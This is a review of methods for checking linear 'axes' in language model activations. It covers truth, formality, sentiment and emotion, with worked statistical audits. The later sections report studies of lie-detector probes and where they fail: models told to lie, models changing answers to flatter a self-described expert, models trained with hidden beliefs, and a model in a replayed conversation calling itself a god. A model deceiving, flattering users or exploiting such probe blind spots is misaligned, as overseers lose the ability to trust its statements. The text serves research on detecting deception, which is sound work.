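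Shifting activations equally far along the axis and a random direction isn't quite a fair comparison. Activations vary little along most random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, so a shift that is ordinary along the axis may go far beyond any real activation along a random direction. A fairer comparison uses random mixtures of the leading principal components that have about the same variance as the axis. Another option is difference-of-means directions computed from shuffled labels.

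The random directions also need the same tuning as the direction being tested. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a score of 65.87 on mathematics problems in 12 languages for directions computed from each language, and 62.43 for random directions of the same length. The scores were close partly because the researchers searched for the best layer, strength and token position for the random directions too. If they had compared the language directions only with no intervention, the gain from that search would have looked like an effect of the directions. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions rarely worked at a fixed strength but often did when the method adapted the strength to each context, so success with an adaptive strength is weaker evidence about the direction.

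If changing activations along the axis has no more effect than changing them along matched random directions, the test gives no evidence that the model uses the axis. The model may still use it, because another pathway may compensate for the change.

A successful intervention can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, studied patching, which replaces an activation's position along a direction with its position from another prompt. A small example, here in the form that appears in the reply to their paper, shows what can go wrong. A network turns an input x into three internal values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

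0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output is x and comes entirely from the third value. The first value also carries x but has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always 0. Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0), which leaves the third value unchanged. The internal values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for x = 5, although the network never uses this direction. The patch works because the first value differs between the two prompts, and patching along this direction uses that difference to change the second value, which is normally inactive.

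Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave the milk to", where the correct name is "Mary". The researchers used optimization to find two directions for the order of the names, one inside an MLP module and one in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the preference usually reversed.

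| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of the direction is the part that can't directly affect the next computation. Removing it eliminated most of the effect in the MLP but little of the effect in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening in the residual stream because information can't bypass it. They also recommend checking which earlier parts of the model write to the direction.

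Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Geiger also co-wrote the published version of the original paper.) They apply the same check to (0, 0, 1), the direction the small network really uses. Patching along it gives 5, but patching along only its connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8, so the correct direction would also fail the check.

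This calculation leaves the connected part at its reduced length. Patching normally requires a direction of length one, and rescaling the connected part to that length returns the output to 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to widen the gap, but here it closes the gap. It does the same for the misleading direction, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this example, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, because its MLP modules have hundreds of outputs.

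Their other objection is that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. That is a fair criticism of the experiment with names, but Makelov and colleagues also found directions that had a strong effect on which facts GPT-2 XL recalled. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part.

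Both groups agree that such patches can affect the output through pathways that are inactive in normal runs. Wu and colleagues consider this an interesting discovery about the network, but it is also a reason to doubt claims that the model normally uses an axis.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions easily produce unnatural activations. Suppose all the activations for a class lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the circle. They found unnatural activations with three common intervention methods, including patching along a difference of means. Some of these activations are harmless because the changes have no effect on later layers,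 but others can activate hidden pathways that happen to produce the expected output.

A researcher who shifts activations along the axis should keep their projections within the range of real ones, and check that each shifted activation is about as close to its nearest real neighbours as real activations are to theirs. Even if the output changes as expected, the test shows only that moving activations along this direction affects the output, and the direction may be a mixture of the concept and something else.

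### A worked audit

Suppose a researcher thinks a model has an axis for the formality of requests. The dataset, invented for this example, has 20 templates, such as asking for a refund, spread evenly over four topics. Each template is written at five levels of formality with two wordings per level, giving 200 requests. The researcher plans to make all five claims and to search over 32 layers and ten components per layer, always at the last token.

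The best result is PC1 at layer 14, which has a variance of 3.0 out of a total of 25. The five formality levels have average positions of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Position correlates with level at 0.82, and a cut-off at 0 correctly classifies 98% of the most casual and most formal requests.

The two wordings of a template at the same level have almost identical activations, so each extreme level has 20 independent requests instead of 40. Counting 20 widens the 95% interval for the gap between the two extreme levels from 3.6–4.4 to 3.4–4.6, which is still well above zero.

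*Shuffled and surrogate data.* The largest eigenvalue after shuffling the columns is about 0.2, far below 3.0. Of 199 surrogates that keep the covariances of templates, levels and coordinates, one matches the real variance of the level averages, so p = (1 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.01.

The researcher shuffles the level labels within each template, keeping the paired wordings together, and repeats the search after each shuffle. The highest correlation in 999 shuffles is 0.44, below the correlation with the real labels, so p = 0.001.

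PC2's variance is 1.9, which is 1.1 less than PC1's. With 20 templates, the error in PC1's variance is about 0.95 by North's rule, close to the gap between the two. When the researcher changes the mix of prompts by leaving out the travel requests, PC1 and PC2 change places, but the plane they span moves by at most 22 degrees. The researcher therefore no longer claims that formality is dominant, only that it lies within the first two components.

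The formal requests in the dataset were also more polite. To separate formality from politeness, the researcher writes 20 new templates that include blunt formal requests, such as "You are required to vacate the premises", and polite casual ones, such as "hey, could you maybe help me out?". The table gives their average positions on the original axis and the share that the original cut-off classifies correctly.

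| | Blunt | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | −2.0 (98%) | 1.2 (12%) |
| Formal | −1.2 (12%) | 2.0 (98%) |

The overall accuracy is 55%. Changing a request's politeness moves it by 3.2 along the axis, while changing its formality moves it by only 0.8, so the claim of transfer fails. If the two concepts have perpendicular directions in the model, the axis is about 63 degrees from the formality direction and 27 degrees from the politeness direction.

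The researcher completes the remaining steps anyway. In the original data, the distances between the averages of levels that are one, two, three and four levels apart are 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9, so the levels lie nearly on a line. In 100 untrained copies of the model, the best correlation is 0.50, which gives a p-value of 1/101. Pushing activations two standard deviations along the axis raises the log-odds that a reply opens with "Dear" instead of "Hey" by 1.3. The largest shift from 99 random directions of the same variance is 0.4.

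Without the new data, the researcher would have reported a formality axis and cited causal evidence for it. Pushing activations along the direction made the replies more formal because the direction partly represents formality, but the same push would also have made them more polite.

Formality and politeness vary independently in the new data, so the data can be used to find a better direction. A pure formality direction would separate the extreme levels of formality by about 1.8 standard deviations and classify 81% of the prompts at those levels correctly, if the spread along it is the same as along the original direction. Testing the new direction would require a third set of prompts, because the second was used to choose it.

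The table lists the main artifacts, how each one looks and the test most likely to expose it.

| Artifact | Visible sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt mix determines PC1 | The leading component changes when group sizes change | Rebalance, drop groups and measure angles (step 5) |
| Swapped or flipped components | Two plots match after exchanging or mirroring axes | Angles between subspaces (step 5) |
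| Repeated templates | Tight clusters, one for each template | Resample templates (step 2) |
| Chance separation in many dimensions | A wide gap that shrinks or vanishes on new prompts | Fit and test on different templates (step 2) |
| Search over layers and components | A faint gradient in one component, often repeated in neighbouring layers | Shuffle labels and repeat the search (step 4) |
| Outlier coordinate | One component with most of the variance and a few extreme points | Remove the coordinate or token and rerun PCA (step 3) |
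| Random walk | A smooth curve across layers or checkpoints | Random-walk surrogates (step 3) |
| Arch from ordered samples | PC2 is high at both ends and low in the middle, or the reverse | Distance against difference in level (step 7) |
| Confounded concept | Good separation that fails or reverses for some combinations | New data that vary the confound independently (step 6) |
| Information already in the words | Untrained models separate the classes too | Untrained copies and control tasks (step 8) |
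| Concept missing from the plot | The classes overlap on PC1 and PC2 | Fit a direction with labels and test it on new prompts (step 6) |
| Misleading intervention | Random directions also work, or activations leave their normal range | Matched random directions and small pushes (step 9) |

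## Checking the evidence for truth axes

The formality axis in the worked audit turned out to be mostly politeness. An apparent truth axis could fail in the same way, because true statements usually share other properties. "Paris is in France" is true, but it also matches the model's belief, meaning the answer that its stored information supports regardless of what a user asks it to say. The text is also likely, because the model gives "France" a high probability after "Paris is in", and most people would say the same. An axis found with statements like this one could follow truth, the model's belief, the likelihood of the text, or common opinion.

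### The case from LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark made the best-known case for a truth axis in 2023, with models that are now several generations old. Their main dataset had 1,496 statements about which country a city is in. Each country appeared about as often in false statements as in true ones, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning that statements ending in "China" were usually true. Other datasets covered Spanish translations, comparisons of numbers, negated statements and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They also borrowed three less tidy datasets, the largest with 31,960 statements.

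In LLaMA-2-13B, the first principal component of the city statements also separated true from false statements in several other datasets, including untidy ones. The plots therefore support the claim that true and false statements separate, and they give a first sign that the same direction works across datasets. They are weak evidence that truth dominates the variation in the activations, because of how the researchers chose the data.

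The probes gave better evidence of transfer. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, they classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in the 13B and 70B models with each of three methods. The two datasets share almost no vocabulary, so the probes can't have relied on particular words or topics.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting likely text. In statements without negation, truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations. In negated statements, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because "France" is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. The researchers then trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely last words in text that was neither true nor false. These probes did worse than chance on datasets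 where truth and likelihood conflict, so the models' activations carry information about truth beyond the likelihood of the text.

Their interventions tested use. The model saw two translations labelled true or false and had to judge a third. The researchers moved the activations for the third along a direction, and divided the change in the model's verdict by the normal gap between its verdicts on true and false statements. A score of 1 means that the model judged a false statement as confidently true as a real true one, or the reverse. These are the scores for LLaMA-2-13B:

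| Source of the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

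The direction from plain and negated statements about cities almost completely reversed the model's verdicts on translations, which is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction. It is harder to say what the model uses, because a direction from text with no truth value (last row) had much of the same effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and likelihood were closely correlated in the translations. Negated translations would have been a better test, since truth and likelihood conflict there. The comparison also lacked random directions of matched variance.

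### Why negation reverses the axis

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe, a small neural network, for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Probes trained on other topics classified statements about science with 81% to 83% accuracy, but their accuracy on negated versions of such statements was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 53% to 60%.

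Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explained the reversal with two directions instead of one. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else in the activation, a simple version of their account is

activation = t·g + t·p·q

Here g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction, assumed perpendicular to g, along which negation swaps true and false. If every statement in the sample is affirmative, p is always 1 and the activation is t·(g + q). The sample then contains no information to separate g from q, so any method will find g + q.

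Suppose that g has length 2 and q has length 3. The dot product of a true affirmative statement with this axis is

(g + q)·(g + q) = 4 + 9 = 13

and that of a true negated statement is

(g − q)·(g + q) = 4 − 9 = −5

False statements have the opposite signs, so the axis classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated statement incorrectly, even though the model represents truth the same way for both.

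The mix of samples causes this, as it did when topic balance changed PC1. If a fraction a of the statements are affirmative, and half of each kind are true, the difference of means points along g + (2a − 1)q.

| Affirmative statements | Direction found | True affirmative | True negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | g + q | 13 | −5 |
| 80% | g + 0.6q | 9.4 | −1.4 |
| 72% | g + 0.44q | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | g | 4 | 4 |

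The difference of means stays reversed until negated statements make up more than about 28% of the sample. Logistic regression would need only a few of them in this noiseless example, because g is the direction with the widest gap between the classes. Levinstein and Herrmann's second experiment suggests that adding negated statements works less well on real activations.

PCA has a different problem. In the balanced sample, the variance is 9 along q and 4 along g, so PC1 is q. True affirmative statements fall on the same side of q as false negated ones. Both kinds name a matching pair, as in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Marks and Tegmark had suggested that a feature such as "close association" could explain why some of their datasets separated in opposite directions. For simple statements like these, t·p is equivalent to association, so q may not represent truth at all.

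Bürger and colleagues used the two-direction account to build a lie detector. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, set out a version of the procedure:

1. Centre the activations of a labelled set of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Use least squares to find a direction that predicts truth.
3. Use logistic regression to find a direction that predicts whether a statement is negated.
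4. Project each activation onto both directions and fit a final classifier to the two coordinates.

*Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier trained on simple statements reached 93.8% accuracy on 52 realistic scenarios in which the model itself lied. An online summary of the paper gives 95% for these scenarios, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. A reader asked whether the general truth direction might be a combination of other features, and the reply was that the tests couldn't rule this out. The direction had worked on new topics, new sentence types and different final punctuation, but it hadn't been shown to work for every possible change in the data.

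The two directions also vary in strength across layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative city statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards, but by the middle layers such probes ranked them correctly. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers g accounted for more than q.

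In the simple formula, the cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements is

(|g|² − |q|²) / (|g|² + |q|²)

If the shares of variance reflect the squared lengths, this value is about −0.58 at layer 7, 0 at layer 12, and positive later. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the two axes were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the computation, not a fixed property of the model.

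### Finding truth without labels

Labels tell a probe what people think is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid them with contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Attach the answer "Yes" and then the answer "No" to each question, and record the activation for each.
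2. Normalize the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, so that the answer word itself doesn't distinguish them.
3. Fit a direction that turns each activation into a probability, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
4. Choose the direction that makes the following sum small over all the questions:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term rewards consistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

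Truth satisfies these conditions, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features do too. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities then always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the training loss is zero even though the probe's output doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

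Their experiments showed that this happens in practice. In one, they added a sentence to each film review saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The unsupervised methods tended to find Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. PCA on the differences within pairs has the same weakness, because it also picks whichever feature varies most.

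*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to the normalization. This step removes the most prominent difference, which is between the two answer words, and the method then uses the next most prominent difference as its measure of knowledge. The paper instead groups similar pairs and normalizes each group separately, much as subtracting topic averages removes topic. This helps with an inserted distractor but can't separate the model's own knowledge from a character's opinion, since both satisfy the same logic.

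### One direction or many?

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports on probes trained on seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. The probes mostly failed to transfer between sets, but they transferred well among three general-knowledge sets. In a plot of Qwen 2.5 7B's activations, the questions clustered by task more than by whether the answer was right.

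These probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, whereas those of Marks and Tegmark predicted whether a statement in the prompt was true. A model may get a biology question wrong because it lacks a fact, and an arithmetic problem wrong because it makes a mistake in an intermediate step. These two kinds of error could leave different traces in the activations, even if the model represented the truth of statements in the prompt along a single direction.

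Low cosines are also weaker evidence than they look. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal, but two directions chosen uniformly at random in 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Noise in the estimated directions also lowers cosines. In the earlier example with 200 prompts and classes 4 standard deviations apart, the estimated direction had a cosine of about 0.4 with the true one, so two independent estimates of it would have a cosine of only about 0.4² = 0.16.

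*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions from science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. In five models, no pair had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value. The tasks may use separate directions, or they may share one that is poorly estimated from the samples. Transfer to new questions is a better guide than cosine similarity.

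Azizian and colleagues tested transfer directly. Probes trained on six tasks together did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. The best combination of the six separate directions also did much worse. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained on over 40 datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* and were more optimistic. They found that more varied training data considerably improved performance on new tasks, while more examples of the same kind mattered less. Six tasks may have been too few to cancel out the features specific to each.

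In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence for a shared direction. They wrote true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. Topic or vocabulary can't easily explain a direction that works across such different statements.

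The same probes scored close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. On this second set, a probe for literal truth would have ranked the statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0, and a probe for doing what the user expects would have scored near 1, so the observed result fits neither.

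A probe can do well on every domain it was trained on even if the model has no single underlying representation of truth. Suppose that one domain has its true and false statements at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another has them at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) classifies both perfectly, although their separate directions are orthogonal. Azizian and colleagues found that training on all tasks worked about as well as adding the separate probes together, as we would expect if the probes' directions combine this way. Ying and colleagues concluded that a general direction exists because one probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them, but that result shows only that one probe can cover them. The transfer among the five types is stronger evidence, because each probe was trained on only one type.

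Ying and colleagues also proposed a better measure of similarity between two probes, w₁ and w₂:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. It predicted transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one of them already classifies that data well, another probe whose scores match will naturally do well too. The near-perfect prediction is therefore not a discovery about truth, but the measure is useful because it ignores differences along directions in which the data barely vary.

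### Rewording, instructions and harder statements

A failure to transfer could come from the probe rather than the model's representations. To rule this out, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on every altered version of their data. They altered the statements by adding typing errors, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, and rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. On the original simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. In all ten models tested, true and false statements became less separable as the model assigned their wording lower probability, and larger models were no more robust.

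The decline also appeared on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain it. Heavy typing errors may make a name unrecognizable, so lost information could still explain some of the decline. Translation and reordering avoid this problem, except where the translation software makes mistakes. The study therefore limits the claim that true and false statements separate, as well as the claim that the separation transfers.

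Poulis and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same statements with and without an instruction. One prompt contained only a statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France," and the other first asked whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the truth directions from the two versions were almost perpendicular, while differently worded instructions gave similar directions. Asking for a judgment also improved transfer in some cases. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to city statements without the instruction, but ranked them with an average AUROC of 0.96 when it was included.

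Probes did less well on harder statements. A probe trained on statements that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the same statements. The researchers suggest that the model solves the two-city version by comparing two facts, without counting. They didn't check whether the model could answer the harder questions, so the weak separation may be partly due to the model not knowing the answers.

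### Truth in conversation

Most of these experiments used isolated sentences or questions. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* found that truth directions transfer well between short conversations, but a direction can track something different in longer ones.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B to the activations at the answers "Yes" and "No". This direction reversed when a user announced that it was opposite day and gave two examples. The researchers therefore fitted a new direction that worked both with and without the opposite-day prompt. They then replayed a conversation in which a model claimed spiritual powers and finally called itself a god.

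The new direction still separated right answers from wrong ones on basic science questions, but on questions about chakras the separation reversed. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to 0%. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, projections onto the direction swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A science fiction story about a conscious model, clearly presented as fiction, had a much smaller effect.

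Lampinen and colleagues think the model adapts its activations to the role it is playing, without changing its underlying knowledge. The alternation between speakers supports this, since stored knowledge is unlikely to change with every turn. Their interpretation also fits the account by Ravfogel and colleagues, whose small model first memorized individual facts and only later separated true from false, which helped its predictions. A feature learned to improve prediction would probably track what kind of speaker is talking.

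von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this on a larger scale, with Bürger among the researchers. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and applied eight existing probes. Many failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Comparing a conspiracy theorist's false claims with an ordinary assistant's true ones is easier, because a probe can succeed by recognizing the character.

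A lie detector needs to track what a model believes, which is harder to establish than what is true. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. When prompts told 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters to lie, two activation probes and two other detectors all tended to improve with model capability. Both probes were much less accurate on the 13 trained models. A detector that read the written reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy on them, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there.

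### Which explanations experiments have separated

| Distinction | Best test so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and text likelihood | Negated statements, where the likely ending is false (Marks and Tegmark) | Separated for simple statements |
| Truth and association | Truth crossed with polarity (Poulis and colleagues) | Separated, but only from the middle layers onwards in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Truth and the answer that suits a role | Characters with false beliefs (von Klinski and colleagues), scripted conversations (Lampinen and colleagues) | Many probes follow the role |
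| The model's belief and what it says | Models with verified hidden beliefs (Cooney) | Activation probes lose much of their accuracy |
| Truth and the model's belief | Probes for errors in the model's own answers (Azizian and colleagues) | Mostly specific to the task, and possibly detecting uncertainty |
| Truth and common opinion | No clean test | Open |

Haller and colleagues could separate true from false answers in TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular errors, but this doesn't settle the last row because they trained their probes on the same dataset. A cleaner test would fit a direction to uncontroversial facts and then apply it, unchanged, to true statements that most people reject and false ones that most people accept. The researcher would also need to check which of these statements the model gets right. If the model shares a popular error, a direction that follows the model's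 belief will label the error true, as would a direction that follows common opinion, and no projection can distinguish the two.

### Verdicts on the five claims

1. *Separation* is well supported for short, clear statements about facts that a model knows, including on held-out data. It weakens with unusual wording and with statements that require counting or several steps of arithmetic.
2. *Dominance* has support only in datasets built to vary in little except truth. In mixed data, the task matters more, and in early layers association outweighs truth even among simple statements.
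3. *Straightness* is untested, because nearly all the studies use two classes. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) treats truth as a cone of several directions, each of which affects the output, and Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions that all classify well. Neither result shows that truth has several dimensions. If the class averages differ along (1, 1), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) can both separate the classes, although the averages still lie on one line. A real test would need graded statements, such as "most", "some" and "no" members of a group having a property, with the true proportion known.
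4. *Transfer* is real but limited. Directions from the middle and later layers of larger models carry over to new topics, to negation and to several kinds of truth. They often fail when a model flatters a user, plays a character or works through a harder problem, which are the cases where a lie detector would be most useful.
5. *Use* has good support in LLaMA-2's judgments of simple statements, though without matched random directions and with likelihood as a remaining explanation. Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues found that directions for particular domains raised the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Lampinen and colleagues could get opposite effects from the same intervention at different points in a conversation.

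## Checking the evidence for sentiment and emotion axes

Sentiment, or how favourable a text is, should be easier to test than truth because it comes in degrees and psychologists have collected ratings for thousands of words. The related term for emotions is valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. Arousal is how activated or calm it is. Fury and gloom are both unpleasant, but fury is high in arousal and gloom is low.

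### Five methods and one set of adjectives

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, made the best-known case for a sentiment axis, using GPT-2 and Pythia, which are small and old by current standards. They wrote film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", and recorded activations at the adjective. They then looked for a direction in five ways:

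- the difference of means
- logistic regression
- PC1
- k-means, which finds two clusters without labels and takes the line between their centres
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimizes a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer.

In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the cosine similarities between these five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Tigges and colleagues concluded that they all approximate a single direction.

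But all five methods used the same adjectives, and different methods can produce directions this similar from pure noise. In the earlier example of 200 random points in 4,096 dimensions with meaningless labels, the difference of means and an unpenalized logistic regression would have a cosine of about 0.98, because both add up the same 200 points with nearly the same weights. A difference of means from 200 new points would have a cosine of about 0 with the first. All five directions could also partly reflect a shared confound, such as word frequency if the positive adjectives were more common than the negative ones.

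Agreement between directions fitted to film reviews, tweets and diaries would be stronger evidence, because the noise and most of the confounds would differ between the datasets. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) removes one confound by comparing positive and negative texts about the same event. It also varies how the texts use sentiment to test whether one shared direction is enough.

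Tigges and colleagues also tested their directions on ordinary web text. They took the most extreme 0.1% of tokens at each end of the axis, and GPT-4's labels matched the axis for 78% to 89% of them, depending on the method. Negation, which reversed several truth axes, caused fewer problems for the sentiment axis. In 27 examples with phrases such as "never fail", the negated word usually moved to the other side of the axis between the first and tenth layers.

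They also patched activations along each direction in Pythia-1.4B. The table shows how often this reversed the model's preference between a positive and a negative answer, at the best layer for each method.

| Direction | Template reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 54% |
| Logistic regression | 86% | 17% |
| Difference of means | 82% | 17% |
| k-means | 73% | 15% |
| PC1 | 73% | 12% |
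| Random | 0% | 1% |

All five directions had some effect on real reviews, but DAS reversed about three times as many as any other method. Similar directions can therefore differ greatly in their effects, since DAS had a cosine of 0.87 with the difference of means in GPT-2. DAS may have found a better sentiment direction, or its optimization may have found a normally inactive pathway, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

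In the most quoted result, Tigges and colleagues took real reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly and removed the DAS direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy (38 of 50 points). Removing random directions caused a loss of less than 1%, but these directions were not matched for variance.

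Removing the direction only at commas lowered performance by 18 points. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have moved information there from other words. This is good evidence that the direction reflects more than vocabulary.

### A stricter control

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used a better control on two small Qwen2.5 models. They computed directions for eight emotions from Reddit comments and projected tweets onto them. A classifier trained on the eight projections distinguished positive from negative tweets with 89% accuracy in one model and 91% in the other. The emotion directions therefore carry information about sentiment in a different kind of text from the one used to compute them.

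They then removed the space spanned by the emotion directions at one layer, and compared this with removing random spaces of the same dimension. They scaled the emotion removal so that both removals changed the activations by the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than removing a random space in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

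These effects are far smaller than the 38-point effect in Pythia, but the experiments differ. Khan and colleagues intervened at one layer instead of all of them, used emotion directions instead of one optimized for sentiment, and may have removed only part of the emotion component because of the scaling. Their results support a small causal role for the emotion directions in classifying tweets, but they don't show that the Pythia effect would disappear with matched controls.

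### Maps of 171 emotions

Recent work has moved from one sentiment direction to maps of many emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made such a map for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. The model wrote 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in all.
2. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all emotions.
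3. They removed the leading components of emotionally neutral text, enough to cover half of that text's variance.
4. They ran PCA on the 171 vectors that remained.

PC1 explained 26% of the variance and PC2 explained 15%. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, the correlation was 0.81 between PC1 and valence and 0.66 between PC2 and arousal.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B, and *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) later repeated it on six Gemma 2 models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used the same 171 emotions with two other models and two new sets of stories. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 27 emotions from labelled Reddit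 comments and compared the components with the model's own ratings of the emotion words.

| Study | Models | PC1 and valence | PC2 and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Six Gemma 2 models | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, best layers | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer | 0.89 | 0.54 (best single component) |

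Valence replicates well, but arousal does not. Small differences in the table could be due to chance, because estimates based on 45 emotions have wide margins of error. For Gemma 2 27B, the 95% interval for valence runs from 0.54 to 0.85.

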